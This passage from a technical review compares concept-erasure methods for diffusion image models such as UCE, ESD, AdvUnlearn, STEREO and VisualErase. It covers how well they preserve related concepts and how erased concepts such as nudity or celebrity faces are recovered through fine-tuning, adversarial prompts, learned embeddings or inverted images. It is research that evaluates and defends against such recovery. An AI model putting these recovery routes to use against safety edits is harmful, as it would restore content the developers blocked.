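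The two UCE results are consistent. Fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities doesn't train the model to reconnect an erased name to a face, but fine-tuning on pictures of the target does, and those pictures also supply the face. The first result shows that UCE resists accidental resurgence for celebrities and objects, but the second has no clear interpretation.

### Meta-unlearning

Several newer methods try to prepare the model for further training before its release. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, do this by simulating the training inside the edit. Let L be the ordinary diffusion loss and θ the current weights. One simulated step on pictures of the target gives

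θ_FT = θ − τ ∇L(θ; target)

where τ is the step size. The edit then adjusts θ to minimise

−L(θ_FT; target) − ζ [L(θ_FT; retained) − L(θ; retained)]

alongside a normal erasure loss. The first term asks for a model that is still bad at the target after the simulated training. The second, weighted by ζ, rewards damage to retained concepts caused by that training. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. They want anyone who retrains the model on nudity, for instance, to lose related abilities such as drawing skin, which would otherwise make nudity easier to relearn.

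To see how this works, let g be the gradient of the loss on the target and h the gradient on retained pictures. For a small step, the expression above is approximately

−L(θ; target) + τ‖g‖² + τζ (g · h)

Let g be the gradient of the loss on the target concept and h the gradient of the retained loss. Making ‖g‖² small slows relearning, because training moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Making g · h negative causes relearning to damage the retained ability. For example, suppose g = (1, 0), h = (0.5, 1) and the step size τ is 0.1. A training step on the target changes the retained loss by −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05, so both abilities improve. If the edit changes h to (−0.5, 1), the same step raises the retained loss by 0.05.

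The approximation describes the start of retraining, and the protection seems to weaken after that. In one example, a single step of retraining on nudity left the model unable to draw a recognisable woman. The model gradually regained this ability over the next 11 steps, though the pictures remained poor.

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 300 steps of further training, on either benign pictures or pictures of nudity. Each cell gives the percentage of pictures that a nudity detector flagged, first for the standard edit and then for the same edit with meta-unlearning. The detector flagged 97.2% of the unedited model's pictures.

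| Edit | No further training | Benign pictures | Pictures of nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3 / 0.0 | 14.8 / 4.2 | 53.5 / 38.0 |
| SDD | 1.4 / 0.0 | 18.3 / 7.8 | 53.5 / 35.2 |
| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 4.2 | 57.8 / 43.0 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 7.8 / 5.6 | 22.5 / 15.5 |

Meta-unlearning helped in every case. It kept nudity low after benign training, but training on nudity still brought a good deal of it back within 300 steps, which is a short run. I would say meta-unlearning delays the concept's return rather than preventing it, and Gao and colleagues describe part of its aim the same way.

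UCE's figure rose by about ten percentage points after benign training, slightly more than ESD-u's, so the resistance to resurgence it showed on other concepts does not extend to nudity. RECE did much better than UCE, both after benign training and after training on nudity. Since RECE is UCE with an adversarial search added, this suggests that the search can help against further training as well as against prompts. The test covers only one concept, and again lacks a control for how fast a model without the concept would learn it.

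Meta-unlearning's protection against retraining did not extend to adversarial prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 64.8% of the time against RECE alone and 62.7% against RECE with meta-unlearning.

### ResAlign

A single simulated training run may look nothing like what users eventually do. Li, Gu and colleagues address this in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) with ResAlign, which simulates many plausible fine-tuning set-ups during the edit to minimise the harmful behaviour that remains after fine-tuning.

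Passing gradients back through every step of every simulated run would be expensive. ResAlign avoids this with a Moreau envelope, a mathematical device that replaces the sequence of steps with one minimisation. Fine-tuning from weights θ becomes the search for new weights θ′ that minimise

L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2ρ

where L_FT is the user's training loss and ρ controls how far the weights can move. This captures the two main facts about fine-tuning, that it lowers the new loss and that it usually ends somewhere near where it began.

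Li, Gu and colleagues found that earlier safety edits largely failed after downstream fine-tuning, even on data with no unsafe content. Models treated with their method, ResAlign, stayed safer across a range of datasets and fine-tuning methods and could still generate benign images. These results don't establish how well ResAlign handles fine-tuning very different from what it simulated, which probably matters more for a public release.

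### DiMUM

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* that erased concepts return because most erasure losses never converge. The erasure loss pushes the weights away from a good solution, but a second loss for retained concepts keeps them close to it, so any later training lets them return. The researchers do not simulate future training.

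Their method, DiMUM, pairs the target's prompts with pictures of an alternative, such as Van Gogh's name with abstract paintings, and trains the model on these pairs with the ordinary diffusion loss. A second loss term of the same form trains it on retained pictures with their own captions. Kumari and colleagues tried very similar mismatched-pair training in 2023 and found it slower than Concept Ablation, but DiMUM adds the claim that the result lasts.

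The argument about settling is convincing for gradient ascent, whose error can grow without limit. It is less convincing for Concept Ablation, which trains the model towards a specific prediction, so its loss has a minimum.

Yuan and colleagues first tested a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They erased one class at a time, then trained the model on the other nine. The highest recognition rate for the erased class during this training, averaged over five erased classes, was 98% for Sfront, which combines gradient ascent with a retention loss, 51% for SalUn and 14% for DiMUM. Some classes still partly returned with DiMUM, with cats reaching 25%.

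Sfront was the easiest edit to undo here, although gradient ascent, a related method, was the hardest to undo in Lu and colleagues' tests with fixed weights. The models and the exact losses differ, and Sfront had a tenth as many editing steps as the other two because it damaged the pictures so quickly. Even so, resistance to learned vectors is not a reliable sign that an edit will survive training.

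The number of editing steps mattered about as much as the choice of method. With half as many steps, DiMUM's average was 52%, about the same as SalUn's with the full number. The second test, on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 art styles, shows the same effect. Yuan and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and then trained the model for 10,000 steps on generated pictures in other styles. The table gives the highest percentage of pictures recognised as Van Gogh during that training.

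| Method | 1,000 editing steps | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| ESD | 100 | 98 | 91 |
| SalUn | 78 | 39 | 9 |
| Scissorhands | 60 | 35 | 12 |
| DiMUM | 17 | 2 | 1 |

A picture counted as Van Gogh if his style was among the classifier's top three guesses. This loose standard somewhat inflates the figures, so the low ones are more impressive. DiMUM was the most durable at every length of unlearning, but SalUn and Scissorhands also became fairly durable with 5,000 steps. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, celebrities erased by those two methods came back around 90% of the time. Shorter edits may be one reason, though the concepts and models also differed. Five thousand steps is also a lot for this model, which had learned its 50 styles in only 20,000.

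Yuan and colleagues did not test UCE, which they group with filters rather than fine-tuning. They also did not train on pictures of the target or search for prompts that revive it. DiMUM's erasure loss covers only the prompts in its unlearning set, so there is no particular reason to expect it to stop an unusual prompt or a learned vector.

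## What does thorough erasure cost the rest of the model?

In Lu and colleagues' tests, the three edits that best resisted learned vectors also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. Bui found that the harm to related concepts is usually even greater. Removing "cat" from a model is far more likely to damage its images of lynxes than its images of houses, because the network's representations of cats and lynxes overlap heavily. Researchers call this concept entanglement. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that the usual scores on everyday captions mostly fail to capture it.

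### EraseBench and later tests

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built the EraseBench benchmark to measure this damage. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods, then prompted each edited model for related concepts, such as similar-looking objects (a tiger after erasing "cat"), artists with similar styles, and things people often mention alongside the erased concept (the moon after erasing "sun"). The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the requested concept. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the other three.

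| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms and subtypes | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

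UCE preserved the most and erased the least. AdvUnlearn and Receler, which both use adversarial training, erased objects much more thoroughly than ESD but did about the same damage to similar objects. When erasing artists, they did considerably more damage than ESD.

Erasure can distort pictures that remain recognisable. After Amara and colleagues erased "cat", an automatic score for freedom from distortion fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE keeps related concepts recognisable, but it seems to distort them as much as the other methods do. Eleven human raters also generally preferred the unedited model's pictures to UCE's.

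These scores date from early 2025, and later benchmarks have found much the same pattern. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and found that erasure did more damage to concepts closer to the target. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five methods on 206 concepts. Most preserved concepts similar to the target less well than random ones, even though most matched or beat the unedited model's Fréchet Inception Distance. The edits also made the models more biased towards drawing men and white people, to varying degrees.

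Later tests give mixed results on whether more robust erasure further reduces accuracy on everything else. In Saha and colleagues' results, RECE left the target in 23% of pictures and UCE in 30%, but RECE's accuracy on everything else was lower (58% against 67%). AdvUnlearn left the target in 25% of pictures and ESD in 33%, with about the same accuracy on everything else (55% and 54%).

### Why erasing cats damages lynxes

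Cats and lynxes share fur, whiskers, pointed ears and a body shape, and their names have similar text embeddings. In Amara and colleagues' tests, the unedited model drew a recognisable lynx 94% of the time. After they erased "cat", the rate fell to 75% with ESD, 74% with AdvUnlearn, 69% with UCE and 12% with Receler.

The changes each method makes suggest why erasing "cat" also damages "lynx", although nobody traced the individual features in these tests. UCE leaves the layers that draw whiskers unchanged, but it moves text embeddings towards the anchor to the extent that they overlap with "cat", so "lynx" moves part of the way too. ESD trains weights that respond to "cat", and many of them also respond to "lynx". An adversarial search extends the edit to more inputs around "cat", some of which may describe felines in general. To limit the harm, Receler confines its changes to the part of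 the picture that shows the target. This protects the background but not a lynx, because the lynx occupies the same part of the picture as a cat would.

A method can spare an erased concept's neighbours partly by erasing the concept too narrowly, which may help explain AdvUnlearn's good score for lynxes. After AdvUnlearn's edit, CLIP still recognised a kitten in 87% of pictures when the prompt asked for one. Receler cut that figure to 2%, but it also cut tigers from 100% to 27%, while AdvUnlearn left them at 99%.

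Pruning can delete a hidden unit that helps to draw whiskers, and the model would then lack that unit when drawing lynxes, whatever the prompt. Related dog breeds similarly disappeared after ConceptPrune erased the English springer. However, there is little comparative evidence. *ActErase* (2026) reports that STEREO erased objects well but harmed other concepts, while ConceptPrune, UCE and ESD erased objects only weakly. Chavhan and colleagues report that ConceptPrune preserved unrelated concepts better than UCE when each method erased several objects at once, but this result doesn't show how closely related concepts were affected.

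### Thirteen methods under one protocol

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, covering two closed-form methods, seven fine-tuning methods and four that intervene during generation. They included AdvUnlearn and STEREO to test whether robust erasure damages neighbouring concepts. They used each method to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one concept at a time.

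The robustness test used indirect prompts, which leave out the target's name but contain words that often accompany it, such as "jockey" and "racetrack" for horses. The unedited model drew the target for 58.7% of these prompts. The table gives results for seven of the methods, averaged over the five targets. The last two columns give accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's.

| Method | Target absent when named (%) | Target present with indirect prompts (%) | Neighbours preserved (%) | Unrelated concepts preserved (%) |
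|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 17.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 12.8 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | 98.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

(The paper's summary gives 99.8% for STEREO in the first column, but its results for the five targets average 98.5%.)

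In Wang and colleagues' comparison, RECE resisted indirect prompts better than UCE, and AdvUnlearn better than ESD, but each preserved fewer neighbours than the method it beat. This trade-off varied widely, though. AdvUnlearn beat SalUn in every column, while STEREO leaked about as much as RECE and preserved only a third as many neighbours, so its results on indirect prompts alone don't justify the damage. STEREO's advantage may be against learned vectors, which it resisted far better than RECE did in Lu and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues tested neither learned vectors nor further training, so their comparison covers only the easiest way to recover a concept.

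The choice of neighbours also exaggerates the damage. When the erased concept was dogs, the neighbours were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs. STEREO cut their score to 1.8%, which is a success if the goal is to remove dogs. EraseBench counts puppies and beagles as things the edit should remove.

Cats are a fairer test because four of their five neighbours were other species (lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs). STEREO preserved 27.6% of the cat's neighbours, while AdvUnlearn preserved 72.4% and produced no cats in 100 pictures from indirect prompts. Thorough erasure therefore harms real neighbours, but much of STEREO's harm was avoidable, at least by this measure of thoroughness.

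### Is there a limit that no method can beat?

Wang and colleagues argue that some of this damage is unavoidable. They run many prompts that produce a concept and record the activations in one cross-attention layer, averaged over the picture. These activations form the concept's region. The entanglement coefficient κ is the fraction of the target's region, by volume, that overlaps with the regions of other concepts:

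κ = volume of the overlap / volume of the target's region

Volumes in such a high-dimensional space are impractical to compute, so they estimate κ from 50 prompts per concept. They count the target's activations that are at least as close to a neighbour's activation as the target's activations typically are to each other. The estimates are 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

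Suppose an edit leaves the target in at most a fraction ε of pictures, whatever the prompt. Let L be the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change for each unit that the activations move. Activations that used to produce the target must then move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts' activations in the overlap must move too, so the average movement γ for prompts about other concepts satisfies

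γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

For horses, κ is about 0.81 and the measured L was 0.174. With STEREO's 7.5% leakage as ε, the minimum is about 4.3. In the experiment, STEREO moved the neighbours' activations by about 9.0 on average, and those of castles and cars by 2.1.

Wang and colleagues' proof of the inequality depends on the assumption that small movements of the activations always cause small changes in the output, even between the original and the edited model. They checked this only within the original model. They also assume that the edit moves every activation in the target's region, including the parts of the region that belong to other concepts.

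The assumption that at least a fraction κ of all prompts about other concepts falls in the overlap is harder to accept, because κ measures how much of the *target's* region overlaps with theirs. If a model could generate 1,000 other concepts and only seven of them overlapped with horses, at most 0.7% of prompts spread evenly across the 1,000 could fall in the overlap, although κ might still be 0.81. The argument is more plausible for close neighbours alone, but it would then depend on how much of *their* regions overlaps with the target's, which would have to be measured.

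Even if the inequality holds, it only sets a minimum on how far the activations move and doesn't limit image quality. The activations for "lynx" could move a long way and the model could still generate a good picture of one. The claim that thorough erasure must visibly damage neighbouring concepts therefore rests on observation rather than proof.

The observations partly support it. As κ rises from castles to dogs, the share of neighbours preserved falls steadily from 32.0% to 1.8% with STEREO and from 83.1% to 63.1% with AdvUnlearn. ESD has no such trend, and its best-preserved neighbours are those of dogs, at 93.5%. On five further targets, the average share preserved over four methods falls only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

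A more direct test also looks weaker on inspection, because Wang and colleagues measured κ in one layer and the movement of neighbours' activations under STEREO in another. The movement appears to match the formula closely, but in the layer where they measured it, κ is similar for castles (0.39) and cats (0.36), and the cats' neighbours still moved three times as far as the castles'.

### Newer models

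Wang and colleagues tested only ESD on Stable Diffusion XL, using three concepts. Erasing a concept with a higher κ again damaged its neighbours more, with 90.9% preserved for cats, 85.0% for castles and 77.1% for dogs. The estimate of κ for castles rose from 0.27 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.72 on XL, so a developer would have to measure κ again for each model.

Flux has no separate cross-attention layer, so the measurement used a substitute for κ, which came out near 1 even for airplanes and teapots. Erasure still damaged neighbours severely. ESD erased dogs about as well as on the older models but preserved only 35.6% of their neighbours, while unrelated concepts stayed at 96.9%. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues trained key and value matrices that process the picture and froze the ones that process only text. This makes the edit closer to ESD-u than to ESD-x, and ESD-u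 was already known to affect related concepts.

### Do better anchors and preserved concepts help?

A developer could reply that these tests use crude edits. Amara and colleagues used the empty prompt wherever a method needed an anchor, and Wang and colleagues gave UCE no concepts to preserve. An anchor closer to the erased concept and a list of related concepts to preserve should both reduce the damage. Double projections also harmed other objects less than UCE did.

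Methods designed to spare other concepts did well in the 13-method comparison, but not much better than AdvUnlearn. Concept Pinpoint Eraser, which trains small gates with an extra loss to preserve other concepts, removed the named target from 99.6% of pictures and preserved 71.9% of neighbours. TRUST, the method from *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, scored 94.2% and 76.4% on the same measures.

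*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that automatically chooses a replacement concept, or anchor, similar in meaning to the target. It reports the strongest robustness and better image generation than earlier methods. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* reports the best balance between erasure and preservation for celebrities, styles and fictional characters. It also finds that STEREO and DUO generally resist adversarial attacks better than its own method but damage other concepts much more. A good anchor can evidently avoid some of this damage, but without matching the robustness of the strongest edits.

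Amara and colleagues tested the reply more directly, though mostly with example pictures. Using "Post-Impressionism" as the anchor for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat did not consistently help. "Internet meme" was a poor choice because it doesn't refer to cats. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms did reduce distortion, raising the average score (higher is better) from 71.9 to 78.3.

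They also erased "cat" while setting the method to preserve tigers, panthers and other similar animals. Images of these animals improved but remained somewhat distorted, and cats gradually reappeared as more animals were added to the preserved set. Entanglement would predict this, because training a model to keep drawing tigers also trains it to keep the fur, whiskers and ears it needs to draw a cat.

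## Why would the four families differ in how easily they are undone?

A network edited to remove cats but keep tigers still contains much of what it needs to generate a cat. Whether it can generate cats again depends on how the edit blocked them, and there are four main explanations for why some edits are harder to undo than others. An edit may destroy information or only rearrange it. It may be in a part of the model that some tests bypass. Later training may reverse it, and it may miss some inputs or some copies of the concept. Parts of these explanations can be proved with algebra and others are supported by experiments, but some are still guesses.

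### Does the edit lose information?

Let M be the factor A B⁻¹ by which UCE multiplies every key and value matrix. If M has an inverse, then for every embedding x, the embedding M⁻¹x gives the edited model exactly the keys and values that x gave the original, so UCE has relabelled the inputs without losing any information. If M has no inverse, it sends some direction to zero, and no text embedding can recover the information in that direction.

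When Gandikota and colleagues erased objects with UCE, they preserved no other concepts. With one target c and one anchor c\*, M turns any embedding x into

x − [(c · x) / (‖c‖² + λ)] (c − c\*)

The edit therefore subtracts a multiple of the difference between target and anchor. It multiplies that difference itself by

(λ + c · c\*) / (λ + ‖c‖²)

and M has an inverse unless this number is zero.

The two-dimensional example follows the same formula, because its preserved embedding is at right angles to the target. With λ = 0.1, the number is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so the difference between target and anchor shrinks from (1, −1) to (0.09, −0.09). The embedding (11, −10) still produces the target's old output. With λ = 0, the number is zero, so the difference becomes (0, 0) and no embedding produces the old output.

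With longer lists of concepts, M still has an inverse whenever A does. A has no inverse only when its determinant is zero. The determinant is a polynomial of degree 768 in λ, so at most 768 values of λ can make it zero, and a developer would choose one only by accident. Gandikota and colleagues interpret the penalty as a stand-in for all the other concepts in the model's vocabulary, but it also makes the edit reversible in principle.

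According to *TRACE* (2025), erasure is complete when the target and a neutral word produce the same keys and values in every layer. A matrix that meets this condition exactly maps the difference between the two embeddings to zero, so it has no inverse. UCE with a penalty only approaches the condition. Double projections meets it if the developer also protects the anchor. If the anchor is unprotected, as in the earlier example of that method, M usually has an inverse. In that example, the embedding (0.25, 0.75) produces the target's old output and is shorter than the target's own embedding.

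CURE's soft weights only shrink the target's directions, whereas true projectors would lose information. In the setting used for nudity, a direction that accounts for half of the total keeps a sixth of its length, so an embedding that extends six times as far in that direction has the original effect. As tested, CURE is therefore reversible in the same sense as UCE.

This algebra shows only that a suitable embedding exists, but a prompt may be unable to produce it. Even a vector learned by textual inversion has to pass through the text encoder, which limits the embeddings it can produce.

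Losing one direction may also have little effect, because other words in the prompt can carry the concept too. The text encoder mixes information between words, which limited the protection that Zhang and colleagues achieved with double projections and also spreads the target through the prompt. According to *MACE* (2024), the other words absorb enough of the target to evoke it. When MACE erases "airplane", it therefore gives each neighbouring word the key that word would have had if the prompt had said "sky".

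Learned vectors brought back most of the objects that UCE had erased, as expected if the edit only relabels inputs. But they worked nearly as well against ESD-x, which has no shared factor M, so these results don't establish that invertibility is the cause. A direct test would compare how often the concept returns when the same closed-form method is run with an invertible edit and with a non-invertible one.

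### Does the edit reach the layers that draw?

Even if an edited matrix has no inverse, the edit removes only information that the matrix would have passed on from the text. The layers that turn a rough shape into a church are still there, and a partly denoised image reaches them directly. On this explanation, UCE and ESD-x are easy to undo because of where in the network they make their changes.

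The best test so far is *VISUALERASE* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair contains the target, and the other is an edited copy without it. For example, a Van Gogh becomes a realistic scene with the same layout, and a celebrity's face becomes the face of someone who doesn't exist.

Let z_src and z_ref be the latents of the two pictures. The method adds noise ε to the first, giving z_t = a z_src + s ε, where a and s set the amounts of picture and noise. It then asks which noise prediction would lead from z_t to the second picture. The answer is

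ε_target = (z_t − a z_ref) / s = ε + (a/s)(z_src − z_ref)

The model is trained to predict the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between a picture and its edited copy, so it learns to treat Van Gogh's style as more noise to remove. It learns this both with the picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. Another loss term keeps its predictions for the edited copies close to the original model's.

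The table gives the percentage of 50 cases in which a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style. The last column is for TINA+, a text-free probe that starts from latents obtained by inverting pictures.

| Edit | Optimised prompt | Learned embedding | Inverted picture, no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96 | 60 | 76 |
| ESD | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| RECE | 64 | 40 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 68 |
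| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Several earlier edits block most text inputs, but a probe that uses no text can still recover the style after any of them. VisualErase also blocks the probe. Its image quality is slightly worse than the original model's (a Fréchet Inception Distance of 14.7 against 14.0), though Xiang and colleagues measured this on everyday captions, which would reveal little about damage to the model's ability to imitate Monet.

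VisualErase differs from the older methods in which layers it trains and what its loss covers. Xiang and colleagues varied the two separately, again with Van Gogh.

| Layers trained | Predictions that the loss covers | Recovered by TINA+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All attention layers | With the prompt | 66 |
| All attention layers | With an empty prompt | 2 |
| All attention layers | Both | 0 |
| Key and value matrices of cross-attention | Both, with the retention term | 46 |
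| All cross-attention matrices | Both, with the retention term | 2 |
| Self-attention | Both, with the retention term | 0 |

The location of an edit does affect how easily it is undone. Training only the key and value matrices, the ones UCE edits, left the style recoverable in almost half of the cases. When the prompt is empty, those matrices receive the same text embedding every time, so editing them can only replace one fixed set of keys and values with another. Also training the query and output matrices, which process features of the picture, reduced recovery to one case in 50. An edit inside cross-attention can therefore be thorough if it includes the query and output matrices.

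But choosing the right layers to train isn't enough. The method in the first row trains every attention layer, including self-attention, and still leaves 66%, not far below the unedited model's 76%. Its training loss covers only predictions made with the prompt, so the model learned to avoid Van Gogh's style when the prompt asked for it but still produced that style without a prompt. This may be why ESD-u, which trains the picture layers but always with the target's name, did better than ESD-x against learned vectors without stopping them.

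These results probably overstate how well VisualErase works. VisualErase and TINA+ were developed by the same group, and VisualErase's training covers much the same situation as the probe, a noisy picture of the target with no text. The inverted pictures also supply part of the target. Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

The nudity result also depends on how the pictures are judged. With the usual detector, optimised prompts succeeded in 30.5% of cases against VisualErase, 25.4% against STEREO and 23.2% against AdvUnlearn. Xiang and colleagues argue that most of these detections are false alarms, and their own stricter rule flags none for VisualErase, though it missed 4 of 19 real positives when they calibrated it. VisualErase's advantage on inverted pictures is much more certain, because even the usual detector gives 19.5% for it and over 90% for the other two.

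All these tests keep the weights fixed, so they can't tell us whether an edit in the picture layers would survive further training.

### What does later training push on?

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to explain resurgence with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Its denoiser is a single matrix W that takes no prompt. A noisy picture is

x_t = √α_t x_0 + √(1 − α_t) ε

where α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The model predicts the noise as W x_t, and training minimises the average of ‖W x_t − ε‖². Erasing a concept means setting W to zero in some set of directions C. If P_C is the orthogonal projector onto those directions, then P_C W = 0.

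If Σ_t is the average of x_t x_tᵀ over the new training data, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = 2 (W Σ_t − √(1 − α_t) I)

Multiplying by P_C removes the first term, because P_C W is zero. What remains is

P_C ∇L = −2 √(1 − α_t) P_C

The new data entered only through Σ_t, which no longer appears. The first step of further training therefore pushes all the erased directions away from zero equally strongly, whatever the new pictures show.

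Suriyakumar and colleagues prove a weaker statement, that the size of P_C ∇L is at least 2 √(1 − α_t) √γ, where γ measures the overlap between C and the space S that the fine-tuning gradients span. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. But they define γ as the smallest eigenvalue of P_S P_C P_S. If S is not the whole space, P_S sends every direction perpendicular to S to zero, so γ is zero. If S is the whole space, γ is still zero unless C is the whole space too, which would mean the developer has erased everything. In every realistic case, the bound therefore guarantees only that this size is at least zero. Their second bound, on how far the weights move, also contains √γ and has the same problem.

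The exact gradient might seem to rescue the conclusion, since the push is always there. It doesn't, because a weight can return without the concept. Take one erased direction and suppose the new pictures vary along it with variance v. The best weight for that direction is

w = √(1 − α_t) / (α_t v + 1 − α_t)

The table uses α_t = 0.5 and assumed variances in this direction of 4 for the original training pictures and 0 for the new ones. The last column gives the share of the noisy value that remains in the model's estimate of the clean picture.

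| Model | Weight w | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 80% |
| After erasure | 0 | 100% |
| After training on the new pictures | 1.41 | 0% |

Setting the weight to zero makes the model predict no noise in that direction, so the noise stays in the picture. Further training raises the weight because the model has to learn to denoise again. If the new pictures have nothing in that direction, the model learns to remove everything there, including the concept. As the weight rises, it passes its original value of 0.28, so the concept could return briefly before training pushes the weight higher.

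The linear model therefore explains why zeroed weights don't stay at zero, but not why an actor's face comes back. It also has no prompt, so it can't distinguish UCE from ESD. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models.

A real cross-attention layer suggests a more useful difference. It computes a key as W_K c, so the gradient from a caption with embedding c is g cᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the key. A training step of size η changes the target's key by

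−η g (c · c_target)

If all embeddings have length 1 and the caption's embedding has a dot product of 0.6 with the target's, the target's key moves 60% as far as the caption's key. If the two embeddings are at right angles, the target's key doesn't move. When it does move, it goes in whatever direction suits the new caption, and there is no particular reason for that direction to lead back to the target's old key.

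The same rule applies to weights that process the picture, with picture features in place of c. Any photograph of a face produces features that resemble those of the erased face, so training on it can also change the response to the erased face. An edit in the picture layers should therefore be harder to bypass with an unusual input but more vulnerable to later training. The formulas are derived, but the claim that picture features overlap more than text embeddings do is a guess that would need to be checked by measurement.

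Some evidence supports this pattern. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) erased Van Gogh's style and golf balls with several methods, then trained each model on up to 500 pictures of other things. After ESD-u, golf balls returned at the first checkpoint and Van Gogh's style at the sixth. After ESD-x, golf balls returned at the fourth checkpoint and Van Gogh's style did not return. Van Gogh's style also stayed erased after UCE, but UCE never erased golf balls in the first place. The test covered only two concepts, but the smaller test by Suriyakumar and colleagues also favoured editing cross-attention.

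Aladawi and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary fine-tuning updating the weights that ESD-u edits. This can't be the whole reason, because full fine-tuning also updates the cross-attention weights. The overlap of features could explain the rest.

Neither account explains why UCE lasted so much better than ESD in the main resurgence test, since both seem to have edited only cross-attention there. Part of the answer may be that ESD-x also trains the query matrices. Another possibility, which builds on Suriyakumar and colleagues' conjecture about UCE's direct mapping to a broader concept, is that ordinary data never contradicts such a mapping. If an actor's name produces a generic person, pictures of ten other actors don't show that this is wrong.

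ESD leaves errors that ordinary training can correct. In the earlier example, it moves the prediction for "church" from 0.8 to −0.4. Related prompts share weights with "church", so their predictions move too, perhaps from 0.7 to 0.4 for "castle". Training on pictures of castles moves the "castle" prediction back toward 0.7 and may also raise the prediction for "church".

Concept Ablation is a problem for this conjecture because it also maps a name to a broader concept, yet Yuan and colleagues found it no more durable than ESD and much less durable than DiMUM. The mapping alone evidently doesn't make an edit last. The part about mistakes may still be right, because DiMUM trains with the ordinary diffusion loss, so it may leave less for later training to correct. One could test this by measuring each edited model's error on the new pictures before further training, then checking whether a larger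 error predicts more resurgence.

Aladawi and colleagues also tried to remove fine-tuning's tendency to undo erasure. A small step on a new loss raises the erasure loss when the gradients of the two losses have a negative dot product (the paper prints the condition with the opposite sign). Their method adds 100 training steps before release. For ESD, these are erasure steps in which a projector removes the part of each update that acts on features of similar-looking things. They claim that later fine-tuning then can't undo the erasure. This doesn't follow, because the projector applies only to the developer's updates, so the user's fine-tuning is unrestricted.

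With ESD-u, the extra steps cut Van Gogh's peak recognition from 71.4% to 28.6%, just below the 30% that counted as a return. Some of that drop may come from longer editing, which made several methods more durable in Yuan and colleagues' tests. But the projector seems to contribute too, because the result depended on which similar concepts were protected. Golf balls returned at the fourth checkpoint when the protected concepts were pearls, eggs and the like, and at the second when they were other sports balls.

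### Does the edit cover every input and every copy?

Adversarial training constrains the model at the inputs its search visited. How well it protects against other inputs depends on how far the change spreads through shared weights, which the loss doesn't control. AdvUnlearn's weakness against learned embeddings is one sign of this, and STEREO is a more extreme example. Its search covered text thoroughly but didn't cover pictures. After STEREO erased Taylor Swift's face, six kinds of text input never brought the face back, but inverted pictures did so 94% of the time.

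A closed-form edit can also include a search, as RECE does. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) collects the directions in which its searches succeeded and adds them, with double weight, to the sum that plays the role of B in UCE, so the fit must account for those directions as well as the concept's name. A second closed-form edit changes a separate set of weights. This widens the coverage, but again only by what the search found.

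How easily pruning is undone depends on whether the deleted weights were the only ones that could draw the concept. Deleting a weight destroys its value but, as with UCE, doesn't necessarily lose information. For example, the matrix [0.5, 0.3; 0.2, 0.4] turns the input (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.2). Pruning the 0.5 leaves [0, 0.3; 0.2, 0.4], which still has an inverse, and the input (−2.33, 1.67) now gives the old output. The earlier layers may not be able to produce such an input, but the zero alone doesn't make the output impossible.

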